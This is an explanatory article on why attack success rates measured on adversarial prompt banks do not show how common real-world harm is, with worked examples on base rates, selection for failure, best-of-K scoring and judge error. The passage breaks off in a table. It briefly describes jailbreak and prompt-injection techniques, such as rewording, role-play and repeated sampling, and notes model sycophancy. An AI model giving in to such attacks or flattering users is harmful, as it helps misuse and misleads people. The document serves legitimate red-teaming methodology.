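# Attack success rates on adversarial prompt banks as a measure of how common real-world harm is

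## Prompt banks, attack success rates and base rates of misuse

Developers and outside researchers test how well a large language model resists misuse by sending it a prompt bank, which is a fixed, curated set of harmful or adversarial prompts. A typical prompt asks for malware, disinformation or help with a weapon. Testers often apply a jailbreak to each request, which is a rewording or other manipulation meant to make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. A judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) then decides whether the output counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that the judge scored as successes.

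Suppose a developer reports that its new model "fails 30% of attacks". That is 30% of a list of requests that somebody wrote or collected because they were harmful. A rate of harm in real use would instead be a share of all the messages, conversations or users in some period, including ordinary requests. The figure therefore doesn't show that 30% of the model's use ends in harm, or that 30% of the people who try to misuse it get what they want, though readers can easily take it to mean either.

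The prevalence of a misuse, failure or harm is the share of all real use in which it occurs. The base rate of misuse is the share of real use in which someone attempts something harmful, whether or not the model complies. This rate is 100% in a prompt bank by construction, so testing on the bank cannot reveal the rate in deployment, which has to be measured from real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, reports on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, both on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response and in real traffic. On the fixed set, the older GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of responses from real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Both measurements show an improvement,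 but the 0.145 is not the share of GPT-4o's everyday replies that were sycophantic. The traffic figures give only a relative fall, so the actual prevalence can't be determined from the card.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact population quantity that a measured number is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that people who report ASRs seldom say what theirs is. On their account an ASR has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model: a statement of who attacks, with what goals and resources, and what counts as success. They write this down as a success criterion *s*, a distribution *D* over harmful requests, and a set of conditions on the attacker. For the simplest case, one attempt per request with one fixed jailbreak, the estimand is

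α = E[ *s*( *L*(τ(*P*)); *P* ) ], with *P* drawn from *D*,

where *P* is the harmful request, τ the jailbreak that transforms it and *L* the model. A tester has access to neither *D* nor *s*. What she has is a bank of *n* prompts and a judge *J*, and she computes

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*( *L*(τ(*P*ᵢ)); *P*ᵢ ).

The estimate can be wrong because the judge departs from the criterion, or because the prompts in the bank are unlike draws from the distribution of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues focus mostly on comparisons, such as whether attack success rates of 65% for one jailbreak and 40% for another show that the first is better. They find that jailbreak research often makes mismatched comparisons, like a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

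The same formula also shows that an attack success rate does not measure how common real-world harm is, though it was written for a different purpose. *D* is a distribution over harmful requests only, so even with a perfect judge and a perfect sample, α would still be a probability conditional on someone making a harmful request in the stated way. The formula has no term for how often people make such requests.

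### From attempts to harm

A model's "harm rate", when the term is used loosely, can mean any of four quantities. The table gives all four per conversation and adds the ASR for contrast. Counting per message or per user would give different numbers.

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (the base rate of misuse) | Conversations in which a user seeks something harmful | All conversations in the period |
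| Harmful outputs | Conversations in which the model produces something harmful | All conversations in the period |
| Harmful outputs acted on | Conversations whose harmful output someone goes on to use | All conversations in the period |
| Harm suffered | Conversations that lead to injury, loss or other damage to someone | All conversations in the period |
| Attack success rate | Harmful goals that the judge scored as successes | All harmful goals in the test |

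A hypothetical example shows how far an attack success rate (ASR) can be from the rate of real-world harm. Suppose one in a thousand of a million conversations contains a harmful attempt, and the model gives in to 30% of these attempts, as it did in the test. The 1,000 attempts then produce 300 harmful outputs, in 0.03% of conversations. If people act on one harmful output in twenty, and a fifth of those 15 cases hurt anybody, 3 conversations end in harm. If the base rate of misuse were one in twenty instead, with the 30% ASR and everything else unchanged, there would be 50,000 attempts, 15,000 harmful outputs and 150 conversations that end in harm.

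The 30% may not apply to real attempts, which can differ from the test prompts in wording and persistence, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The chain also starts with a malicious user, but some failures don't involve one. A sycophantic answer can hurt a person who meant no harm, so the prevalence of harmful outputs can exceed the base rate of misuse.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT

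Three prompt banks from 2023 and 2024 shaped how the field reports attack success rates, and their makers were fairly clear about what the banks were for.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, the first of these prompt banks. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed samples of them to a language model without safety training and had it produce similar ones. The paper describes 500 instructions, but the set in circulation has 520. Their stated purpose was to evaluate how well their own automated jailbreak got around a model's guardrails, and they expressly declined to debate what content a model should allow.

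Their results illustrate why the definition should include the attacker's conditions, because a model has no single failure rate until someone specifies the attacker. On 388 of these instructions, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% when the researchers simply asked. When they tried several machine-generated jailbreaks on each instruction and counted it as a success if any one worked (a form of best-of-K scoring), the rate was 86.6%. The two rates were 8.0% and 46.9% for GPT-4, and 0% and 2.1% for Claude 2.

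Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a common test for attacks and defences, having found at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier work. They summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used the summary as a guide to write 400 harmful text requests and another 110 involving images. They then used the benchmark to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench's focus as robust refusal under adversarial pressure.

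Two design choices in HarmBench limit what its scores show about real-world harm. An attack counts as successful if the model clearly attempts the task, even if it produces a keylogger script that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate whether a model complies from how capable it is. They also removed requests that many people make for innocent reasons, such as a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, which plausibly comes from far more students and researchers than people with bad intentions. This filter is sensible for a test of refusal, but it excludes the ambiguous requests that involve many of a deployed model's harder decisions.

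StrongREJECT, also from 2024, was a response to inflated claims about jailbreak success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce the result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their bank has 313 prompts in six categories, about 70% of them new and the rest from existing sets, and they checked that current models from the major providers refused every one. To measure how useful a jailbreak would be to an attacker, they score a refusal as zero and rate any other answer on how specific and convincing it is.

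None of these teams set out to sample what people ask chatbots. StrongREJECT comes closest to reflecting what a real attacker cares about, but it includes only prompts that models already refuse.

Researchers still use these banks, though they are old by the standards of the field. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, used AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a bank of 100 harmful requests, as established safety tests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) used HarmBench's 400 text requests as a ready-made set of harmful prompts. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) say that fixed sets still dominate evaluation, and object that scores cluster near 0% or 100%, where they no longer distinguish models.

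*Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of overtly incriminating phrases that "even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use". Its word counts show that such phrases are common in both prompt banks, but counting words in a test set can't establish how real attackers write.

The most recent large effort is from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with openly available weights on 264 selected prompts, 24 for each of eleven types of hazard, first unaltered and then under eleven known jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The headline measure is this difference of 7.57 percentage points, called the Resilience Gap, which shows how much safeguards weaken under attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than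 without it, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Because the gap can be negative, it describes how safeguards behave and is a poor measure of how much harm occurs.

### How the figures travel

An ASR is a single percentage that is easy to produce and ranks rival models, so it is widely repeated. Developers publish closely related figures in their system cards. For example, OpenAI reported that under known jailbreaks the main GPT-5 chat model avoided unsafe output on 93.4% of prompts about illicit activity and non-violent crime, and the reasoning version on 99.5%. (The card labels this test StrongReject, but its base prompts come from OpenAI's own refusal tests.) Readers can easily turn the first figure into the claim that 6.6% of criminal requests get through, even though OpenAI warns in the same card that another of its test sets is hard by design.

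Benchmark organisations turn attack success rates into grades and rankings. Maple and colleagues say that jailbreak benchmarks support deployment decisions, risk management and "emerging governance requirements", among other things, so test scores reach compliance officers and regulators who never see the prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an ASR already merges the degree of compliance, the severity of the output, the resources spent on the attack and the sensitivity of the result to test settings. Headlines that report the ASR also leave out the threat model.

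The best-documented case is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese start-up that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. At the end of that month Cisco, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, published a test in which an automated jailbreaking program attacked R1 with 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench. All 50 succeeded, which Cisco reported as a "100% attack success rate". It called the results alarming and presented them as the answer to how safe R1 was compared with its rivals. It also recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, which Cisco itself sells.

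The press presented the result as a broader finding about risk and safety. Fortune (2025) described the post as a report about "the risks associated with the usage of DeepSeek", and Gizmodo ran the headline *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*. Futurism relayed a Cisco executive's remark that jailbreaks increase liability and business risk once companies build models into important complex systems. That may well be right, but the 50 prompts did not test what follows from a jailbreak in a company's systems.

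The test had some value as a comparison of safeguards, and nobody in this chain wrote that all use of R1 ends in harm. Futurism reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 96% in the same exercise, while Capacity gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1. The sample was also large enough for its purpose, since fifty successes in fifty random draws imply, with 95% confidence, that the attack would work on more than about 94% of HarmBench's 400 text requests. But that result applies only to those 400 requests. The post has no figure for how many people tried to misuse R1, how many of them used a jailbreak, or what they did with the answers. One commenter on the post asked how many actual attacks on language models had been reported, and suggested that deployment results would help put the risk in perspective.

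## Why a rate on selected hard prompts is not a population rate

How many people actually attack language models, which is what the commenter on Cisco's post wanted to know, determines how much weight an ASR deserves in an estimate of prevalence. To see why, divide all real use into groups, or strata, so that every conversation belongs to exactly one of them. Then

prevalence of harmful outputs = Σ *w*ₛ × *f*ₛ,

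where *w*ₛ is the share of all conversations that belong to stratum *s*, and *f*ₛ is the share of that stratum's conversations in which the model produces something harmful. The identity holds however one draws the strata. A bank of jailbreak prompts gives an estimate of one *f*ₛ, the one for jailbreak attempts, and of none of the shares.

### A worked example

Take 100 million conversations and three strata, with invented numbers throughout.

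| Stratum | Share of use | Conversations | Failure rate | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99.5% | 99,500,000 | 0.001% | 995 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.49% | 490,000 | 2% | 9,800 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.01% | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| All use | 100% | 100,000,000 | 0.0138% | 13,795 |

The model produces something harmful in about 14 of every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries the same model on a bank of jailbreaks reports a rate of 30%. Both rates are correct, though the second is more than 2,000 times as high.

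Plain requests only occasionally get a harmful answer, but they produce most of the harmful outputs here because there are 49 such conversations for every jailbreak attempt. Halving the jailbreak ASR to 15% would prevent 1,500 harmful outputs, or 11% of the total, while halving the failure rate on plain requests would prevent 4,900, or 36%. A tester who used only jailbreaks would not notice the second improvement.

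The bank can also rank two models in the wrong order. A hypothetical second model with a jailbreak ASR of 15% that complies with 3% of plain harmful requests would look twice as safe on the bank. With the same users, though, it would produce 17,195 harmful outputs, a quarter more than the first model.

The failure rate for ordinary requests is tiny, but it can greatly affect the total number of harmful outputs. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, ordinary conversations would produce 9,950 harmful outputs, slightly more than plain harmful requests do. A bank that contains only harmful requests would give the same attack success rate in both cases.

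One fair objection is that the identity gives every harmful output equal weight. People who make the effort to jailbreak a model may want more harmful outputs, and if each of their successes did ten times the damage of any other harmful output, jailbreaks would account for about three quarters of the damage in the example. That would be a good reason to work on jailbreaks first, but the calculation would still require the shares, plus a severity for each stratum.

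### Reweighting the results

Pollsters who reach too many old people give each old respondent less weight. Testers can sometimes do the same with prompts. Suppose a bank has 200 plain harmful requests and 200 jailbreaks, and the model fails on 4 of the plain requests and 60 of the jailbreaks. The overall ASR is 16%. In the example above, plain requests make up 98% of the harmful requests in real use and jailbreaks only 2%, so the reweighted rate is

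0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.56%.

Harmful requests make up 0.5% of use, so this rate implies 12,800 harmful outputs per 100 million conversations. The estimate from the reweighted bank leaves out only the 995 failures in ordinary use.

This worked because the example supplied the shares. In reality the shares are base rates of misuse, which outsiders can't see and a developer has to estimate from its own traffic. A developer that has made those estimates could score a sample of the same traffic directly, and would have less need of the bank.

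Even if the shares were known exactly, the estimate would be rough. Four failures in 200 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 5%. Because plain requests are common in real use, that range corresponds to roughly 2,500 to 25,000 harmful outputs. A tester measuring prevalence would make far more than half of the prompts plain requests, which a tester looking for weaknesses has little reason to do.

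Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of real use in which the model might fail has to appear in the bank. If *Q* is the distribution of test prompts and *P* is the distribution of real use, each test prompt *x* gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). A prompt for which *Q*(*x*) is zero has no test result to weight. This is why the ordinary failures dropped out of the calculation, and any category of harm that the bank's makers left out drops out too.

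### Spectrum bias

Weighting the strata does not correct for differences within a stratum. The 2% and 30% figures are right only if the bank's plain requests and jailbreaks resemble those that real users send.

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, in an article on why many diagnostic tests that first looked excellent later proved to be of little use. One reason they gave was that the early studies had covered too narrow a range of patients. A cancer test easily separates people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers. In a clinic, where doctors see early tumours and other illnesses that resemble cancer, the same test misses more cancers and raises more false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, depends on which sick people take it.

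An ASR depends on the choice of harmful requests in the same way. AdvBench's blunt instructions are a bit like patients with advanced disease. A model recognises them easily, so its refusal rate on them may make it look safer than it is. Prompts that testers chose because they defeated earlier models have the opposite effect. The choice of patients in the cancer example makes the test look better than it is, but the choice of prompts can bias an ASR in either direction, and one can't tell which from the ASR alone.

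The comparison is too favourable to prompt banks in one respect, because attackers, unlike tumours, can learn from published research how they are detected and change their methods to avoid it.

### What a clean result rules out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues briefly that this problem also applies when the ASR is low, because a model that refuses every prompt in a bank is not necessarily even fairly safe in use.

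Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the model produces something harmful in response to prompt *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. A clean result on *n* independent prompts from *Q* puts an upper limit on the average of *h* over *Q*. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur puts that limit at 0.57% with 95% confidence. But the clean result puts no upper limit on the average of *h* over *P*. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in some region *A* and nowhere else, and *A* is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. The test will nearly always come back clean, yet the model will fail nearly every time somebody uses it. Adding prompts from *Q* only tightens the limit on *Q*.

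No real model behaves like this, and Kaur doesn't suggest that one does. Most of the paper defends benchmarks as evidence about fairly common failures. But the extreme case shows that going from test to deployment always requires an assumption about how *P* relates to *Q*, which people who cite a clean result rarely state.

One possible linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than, say, ten times as common in real use as in the bank. The deployment rate could then be at most ten times the bank rate, so the 0.57% would give an upper limit of 5.7%. The inference is valid, but the assumption fails for any finite multiple because ordinary requests make up about all of real use and none of the bank.

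Most people probably assume that because the prompts in the bank are hard, the model must fail less often on everything else. If that is true, 0.57% is an upper limit on prevalence, but a loose one. It allows 570 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations, about forty times the rate in the worked example. By the same reasoning, an ASR of 30% shows only that prevalence is below roughly 30%, which everyone already accepted.

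The difficulty assumption can also be false. Jailbreaks made three models in the MLCommons test safer, so prompts that look harder aren't always harder for the model. Kaur points to published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. A model can evidently refuse the wordings in a bank and comply with the same request in other words. A bank of harmful requests also doesn't test for failures such as sycophancy.

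### How far the banks are from ordinary use

Kaur also tried to measure how far the distribution of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench is from that of real queries, using 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur converted each prompt into numbers in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The second uses a small neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

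| Similarity | By words (TF-IDF) | By meaning (neural embedding) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are a little over three times as similar to each other as to real queries, whichever method one uses. They also differed from real queries on two other measures of the distance between distributions.

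This confirms the undisputed point that the banks are not samples of ordinary chatbot use. Part of the result would hold for any test set on a narrow subject. In a list of 500 cooking questions, the questions would also resemble each other more than they resembled general chat, which is so varied that two random queries may have little in common. An estimate of prevalence also needs similarity of failure rates, which similarity of wording does not establish.

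More surprisingly, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022, depending on the measure) as they are from real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two banks together do not determine a deployment distribution, and that they come from a narrow, partly redundant region of adversarial prompts. The distances support the first claim better than the second, since two largely redundant sets should be closer to each other than to real queries.

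A more important limit, which Kaur states explicitly, is that the comparison doesn't measure how far the banks are from real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use. A bank could be far from ordinary use and close to what attackers send, which is what its designers want. Checking this would take a large collection of real adversarial traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building it more urgent than enlarging the existing banks. In the worked example, the comparison shows that a bank poorly represents the 99.5% of requests that are ordinary, but not how well it represents the other 0.5%.

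### Selection for failure

Some test sets consist of conversations from real use, but a rate measured on them is still not a population rate if the testers kept those conversations because an earlier model handled them badly.

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 harmful requests from real traffic. Its current model fails half the time on 100 of them and 1% of the time on the other 9,900, so the model's average failure rate is 1.49%. The developer runs each request once and gets about 149 failures, 50 from the hard requests and 99 from the rest. It keeps the requests that failed as its set of challenging prompts.

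The model's failure rate on these prompts was 100% by construction in the run used to select them. If the same model is run on them again, it fails on about 25 of the 50 hard prompts and 1 of the other 99, or 17% overall. The drop is due to regression to the mean, not an improvement in the model. Many of the prompts were in the set because of a single chance failure that didn't recur on the second run. The 17% is still more than ten times the model's real average on harmful requests, because hard prompts are heavily overrepresented in the set.

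A new model with the same average failure rate, 1.49%, but weaknesses unrelated to the old model's would fail on about 2 of the 149 prompts. A chart in a safety report would show the failure rate dropping from 17% to 1.5%, though users would encounter just as many harmful outputs as before. Successive models from one developer usually share many weaknesses, so the real effect should be smaller, but the test would still overstate the failure rates of the models that the developer used to build it.

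OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a jailbreak test with prompts written by other models, which were instructed to jailbreak past GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges that their lower scores are expected because of how the prompts were made. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data. That is a good precaution against Astra having learned one attacker's habits, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

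OpenAI's test of factual errors has a similar structure. It uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake, and the Astra card reports two scores. One is how often a model repeats the flagged mistake, so a new model could do well by making different mistakes. The other counts any factual error, which is a fairer comparison, although OpenAI warns that both error rates should be much higher than in production.

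Reweighting by topic or type of attack can't undo selection for failure, because within each topic the prompts are still the ones that a model got wrong. In principle, weighting each prompt by the inverse of its chance of entering the set would correct the estimate. In the example, the hard prompts had a 50% chance, so each counts for 2, and the others had a 1% chance, so each counts for 100. The old model's second run then gives (25 × 2 + 1 × 100) / 10,000, or about 1.5%, which is the correct rate. But the developer could assign these weights only if it already knew how likely the model was to fail on each prompt. Two thirds of the estimate would also come from a single failure.

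### Saturation and replacement

Developers keep having to make their tests harder. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. It introduced a harder set and planned to stop publishing the old one. Before launching GPT-5.4, it also replaced its StrongREJECT-based jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. By September 2026, recent models had saturated two of its tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), and it dropped those too.

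Switching to a harder prompt set is sensible if the purpose is to compare models, but it complicates the trend in published failure rates. The rates fall as models improve, then jump when a developer introduces a harder set, even though no user's experience has changed. A plot of these rates over several years would mostly reflect the developer's choice of tests.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

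OpenAI's harder set, the Production Benchmarks, is the clearest public example of selection for failure. OpenAI built it around real cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The score is the share of outputs that do not violate OpenAI's policies. It was called "not_unsafe" until OpenAI renamed it in the Astra card.

OpenAI's description of the set has become more careful. The GPT-5 card described the conversations as "representative of production data", which a reader could easily take to mean a random sample. By the GPT-5.4 card, the description had become "representative of challenging examples from production data", with a warning that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra repeat this warning.

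OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers both challenging prompts and a more representative set. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, so 17.8% of its outputs violated the policy. To estimate the rate on the second set, OpenAI took conversations broadly typical of recent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be potential harassment violations. The failure rate on the challenging prompts is about 320 times as high.

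The 0.056% figure is a rough estimate. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The figure also covers the model alone, without the other safeguards around it, so the company expects users to encounter a lower rate. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the gap would still be more than thirtyfold.

If GPT-5.5 fails on 17.8% of all real turns that are as hard as those in the challenging set, the prevalence identity implies that such turns make up at most about 0.3% of traffic. Otherwise, they alone would produce more violations than the estimate for all traffic.

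A hard set is still useful to developers because it produces enough violations to compare models. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would be expected to produce less than one harassment violation in 1,000 random turns, which is too few to tell whether the next model was better. It would be expected to produce 178 in 1,000 challenging prompts, so a real improvement would be easy to see.

Scores in the hard set don't show which kinds of violation are more common. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment prompts and 5.9% of those about sexual content involving minors, but these rates reflect how hard the examples in each category were. Some of the categories also seem to be small. The extremism scores across several cards (0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962, 0.981) are all consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5's apparent decline from 1.000 to 0.925 came from four conversations.

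Selecting for failures can also select for scoring mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

### Newer cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again has both kinds of result. The representative method, now called deployment simulation, replays past conversations with the new model's replies to estimate failure rates before release. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI warns that this rate is not comparable with the 56 per 100,000 in the GPT-5.5 card, because it changed its method significantly between the two. It also merged harassment with hate in the challenging set, so the April comparison can't be repeated for harassment.

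For sexual content, results on the challenging prompts can be compared with results from simulations of real traffic. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.944, so the new model looks the same or very slightly better. But in the simulations, the violation rate rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

The increase may not be real, because OpenAI used a threshold at which one test in ten would show a change by chance and made no correction for testing several categories. Even if the increase is real, the two results don't contradict each other. Under the identity, a model can hold steady on a few hard cases while getting somewhat worse on a much larger number of easier ones.

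The ratio between the two kinds of result also varies. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate for sexual content is about 75 times as high on challenging prompts as in simulated traffic, compared with 320 times for harassment in the April card. The change of method may explain part of the difference, but there is no reason to expect a single factor to convert rates on hard prompts into prevalence.

In *GPT-5.6*, the outside commentator thezvi welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to production traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements "so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice". That seems right for hateful text, where the harm depends largely on how much of it there is. It would be a bad rule for help with biological weapons, because even one success could matter more than a great many hateful outputs.

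OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of the ChatGPT models, includes a test in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable messages fell from 0.967 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change that tripled the failure rate. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments. The new model may be worse only in conversations that real users rarely have, or the failures may be too rare in real use for experiments of that size to detect a rise. OpenAI released the model and said that it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

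## How attempt counts and judges change the rate

Two testers can run the same prompt bank on the same model and report very different attack success rates (ASRs), because each chooses how many attempts to allow per request, how to combine the results, and what to use as a judge. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing only these choices moved a small model's ASR on 50 AdvBench requests from 0% to 100%.

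Chouldechova and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 that the number of attempts is part of the estimand, the quantity being estimated. A tester who allows one attempt and a tester who allows several hundred are estimating different quantities, so larger samples won't make their results agree.

### What counts as one success

Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an ASR is a share of goals, not of attacks. A tester who attacks each goal many times therefore needs a rule for turning the results for that goal into one success or failure.

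Suppose a jailbreak has two settings, and a tester tries each once on 100 goals. The first setting succeeds on goals 1 to 40 and the second on goals 31 to 60. The better setting has an ASR of 40%. If a goal counts as a success when either setting works, the ASR is 60%. Of the 200 individual attempts, 35% succeed. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both the methods that give 40% and 60% here, and they often don't make clear which one they mean.

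*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns developers against relying on the figure for the most successful setting. In its tests of two jailbreak families, other settings succeeded on prompts where that one failed, so blocking only that setting would leave those prompts exposed. Which of the three figures, if any, is right for estimating prevalence depends on the settings real attackers use and whether they switch when one fails.

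### Best-of-K scoring

One-shot scoring uses a single output per goal. Under best-of-K scoring, a goal counts as a success if any of *K* outputs succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then each fails with probability 1 − *p* and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
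|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from Huang and colleagues' test of a jailbreak that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They tried 49 settings with 8 samples each, or 392 outputs per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising output for each goal, and the judge then assessed it. On Llama 2 13B Chat this gave an ASR of 0.89. GCG, an established attack, scored 0.31, but they had generated only one output per goal from its final prompt. They concluded from this comparison that their jailbreak was more effective.

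As the table shows, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed about 98% of the time under the first procedure and 1% of the time under the second. The new method may still be better, but comparing 0.89 with 0.31 doesn't show that it is. GCG had already produced 500 candidate prompts for each goal as it ran, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring it on the best of 392 of them for a closer match.

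They also reran the experiment with 49 samples at every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as randomness increased. The added randomness hardly changed the average chance of success, but spread it over more prompts. If 20 prompts in 100 always succeed and the others never do, both ASRs are 20%. If all 100 prompts succeed a fifth of the time, the one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is almost 100%.

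Attempt counts can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts per goal, but gave the unaltered requests a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the same 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a very random setting, and got an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effect could have come from asking 50 times.

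### Working back to a single attempt

A reader can't use the formula to recover the one-shot rate from a best-of-K score alone, because the formula assumes that every goal has the same *p*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections broke through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. With a uniform 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The observed rates are probably lower because some targets almost never give way, however often an attacker tries.

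*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with parameters *a* and *b*. For large *N*, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then approximately

[Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*⁻ᵃ,

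where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter *a* is small when many requests have almost no chance of success, and the ASR then rises slowly with further attempts.

The effect on prevalence estimates can be large. If the 30% ASR for the hypothetical 10,000 jailbreak conversations came from best-of-50 scoring and real users try only once, their success rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30%, even if the bank's goals are perfectly typical. It would be 0.7% if every goal had the same chance of success on each attempt, because fifty attempts at 0.7% give a 30% chance of at least one success. It would be 30% if the model always complied with three goals in ten and never with the rest. The number of harmful outputs could therefore be anywhere from 71 to 3,000, and the best-of-50 score doesn't narrow that range. A one-shot score, by contrast, understates the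 success of attackers who retry.

Developers report results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared their documents on prompt injection in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score on its own test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures showing that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Sol's rate for a single attempt was 3.1%, so comparing that figure with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would hide most of the tenfold difference.

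### Errors by the judge

The judge's mistakes also change the rate. For one-shot scoring, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true probability of success. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

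In their example, two models are equally safe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. The first model nevertheless gets an expected ASR of 0.46 and the second gets 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
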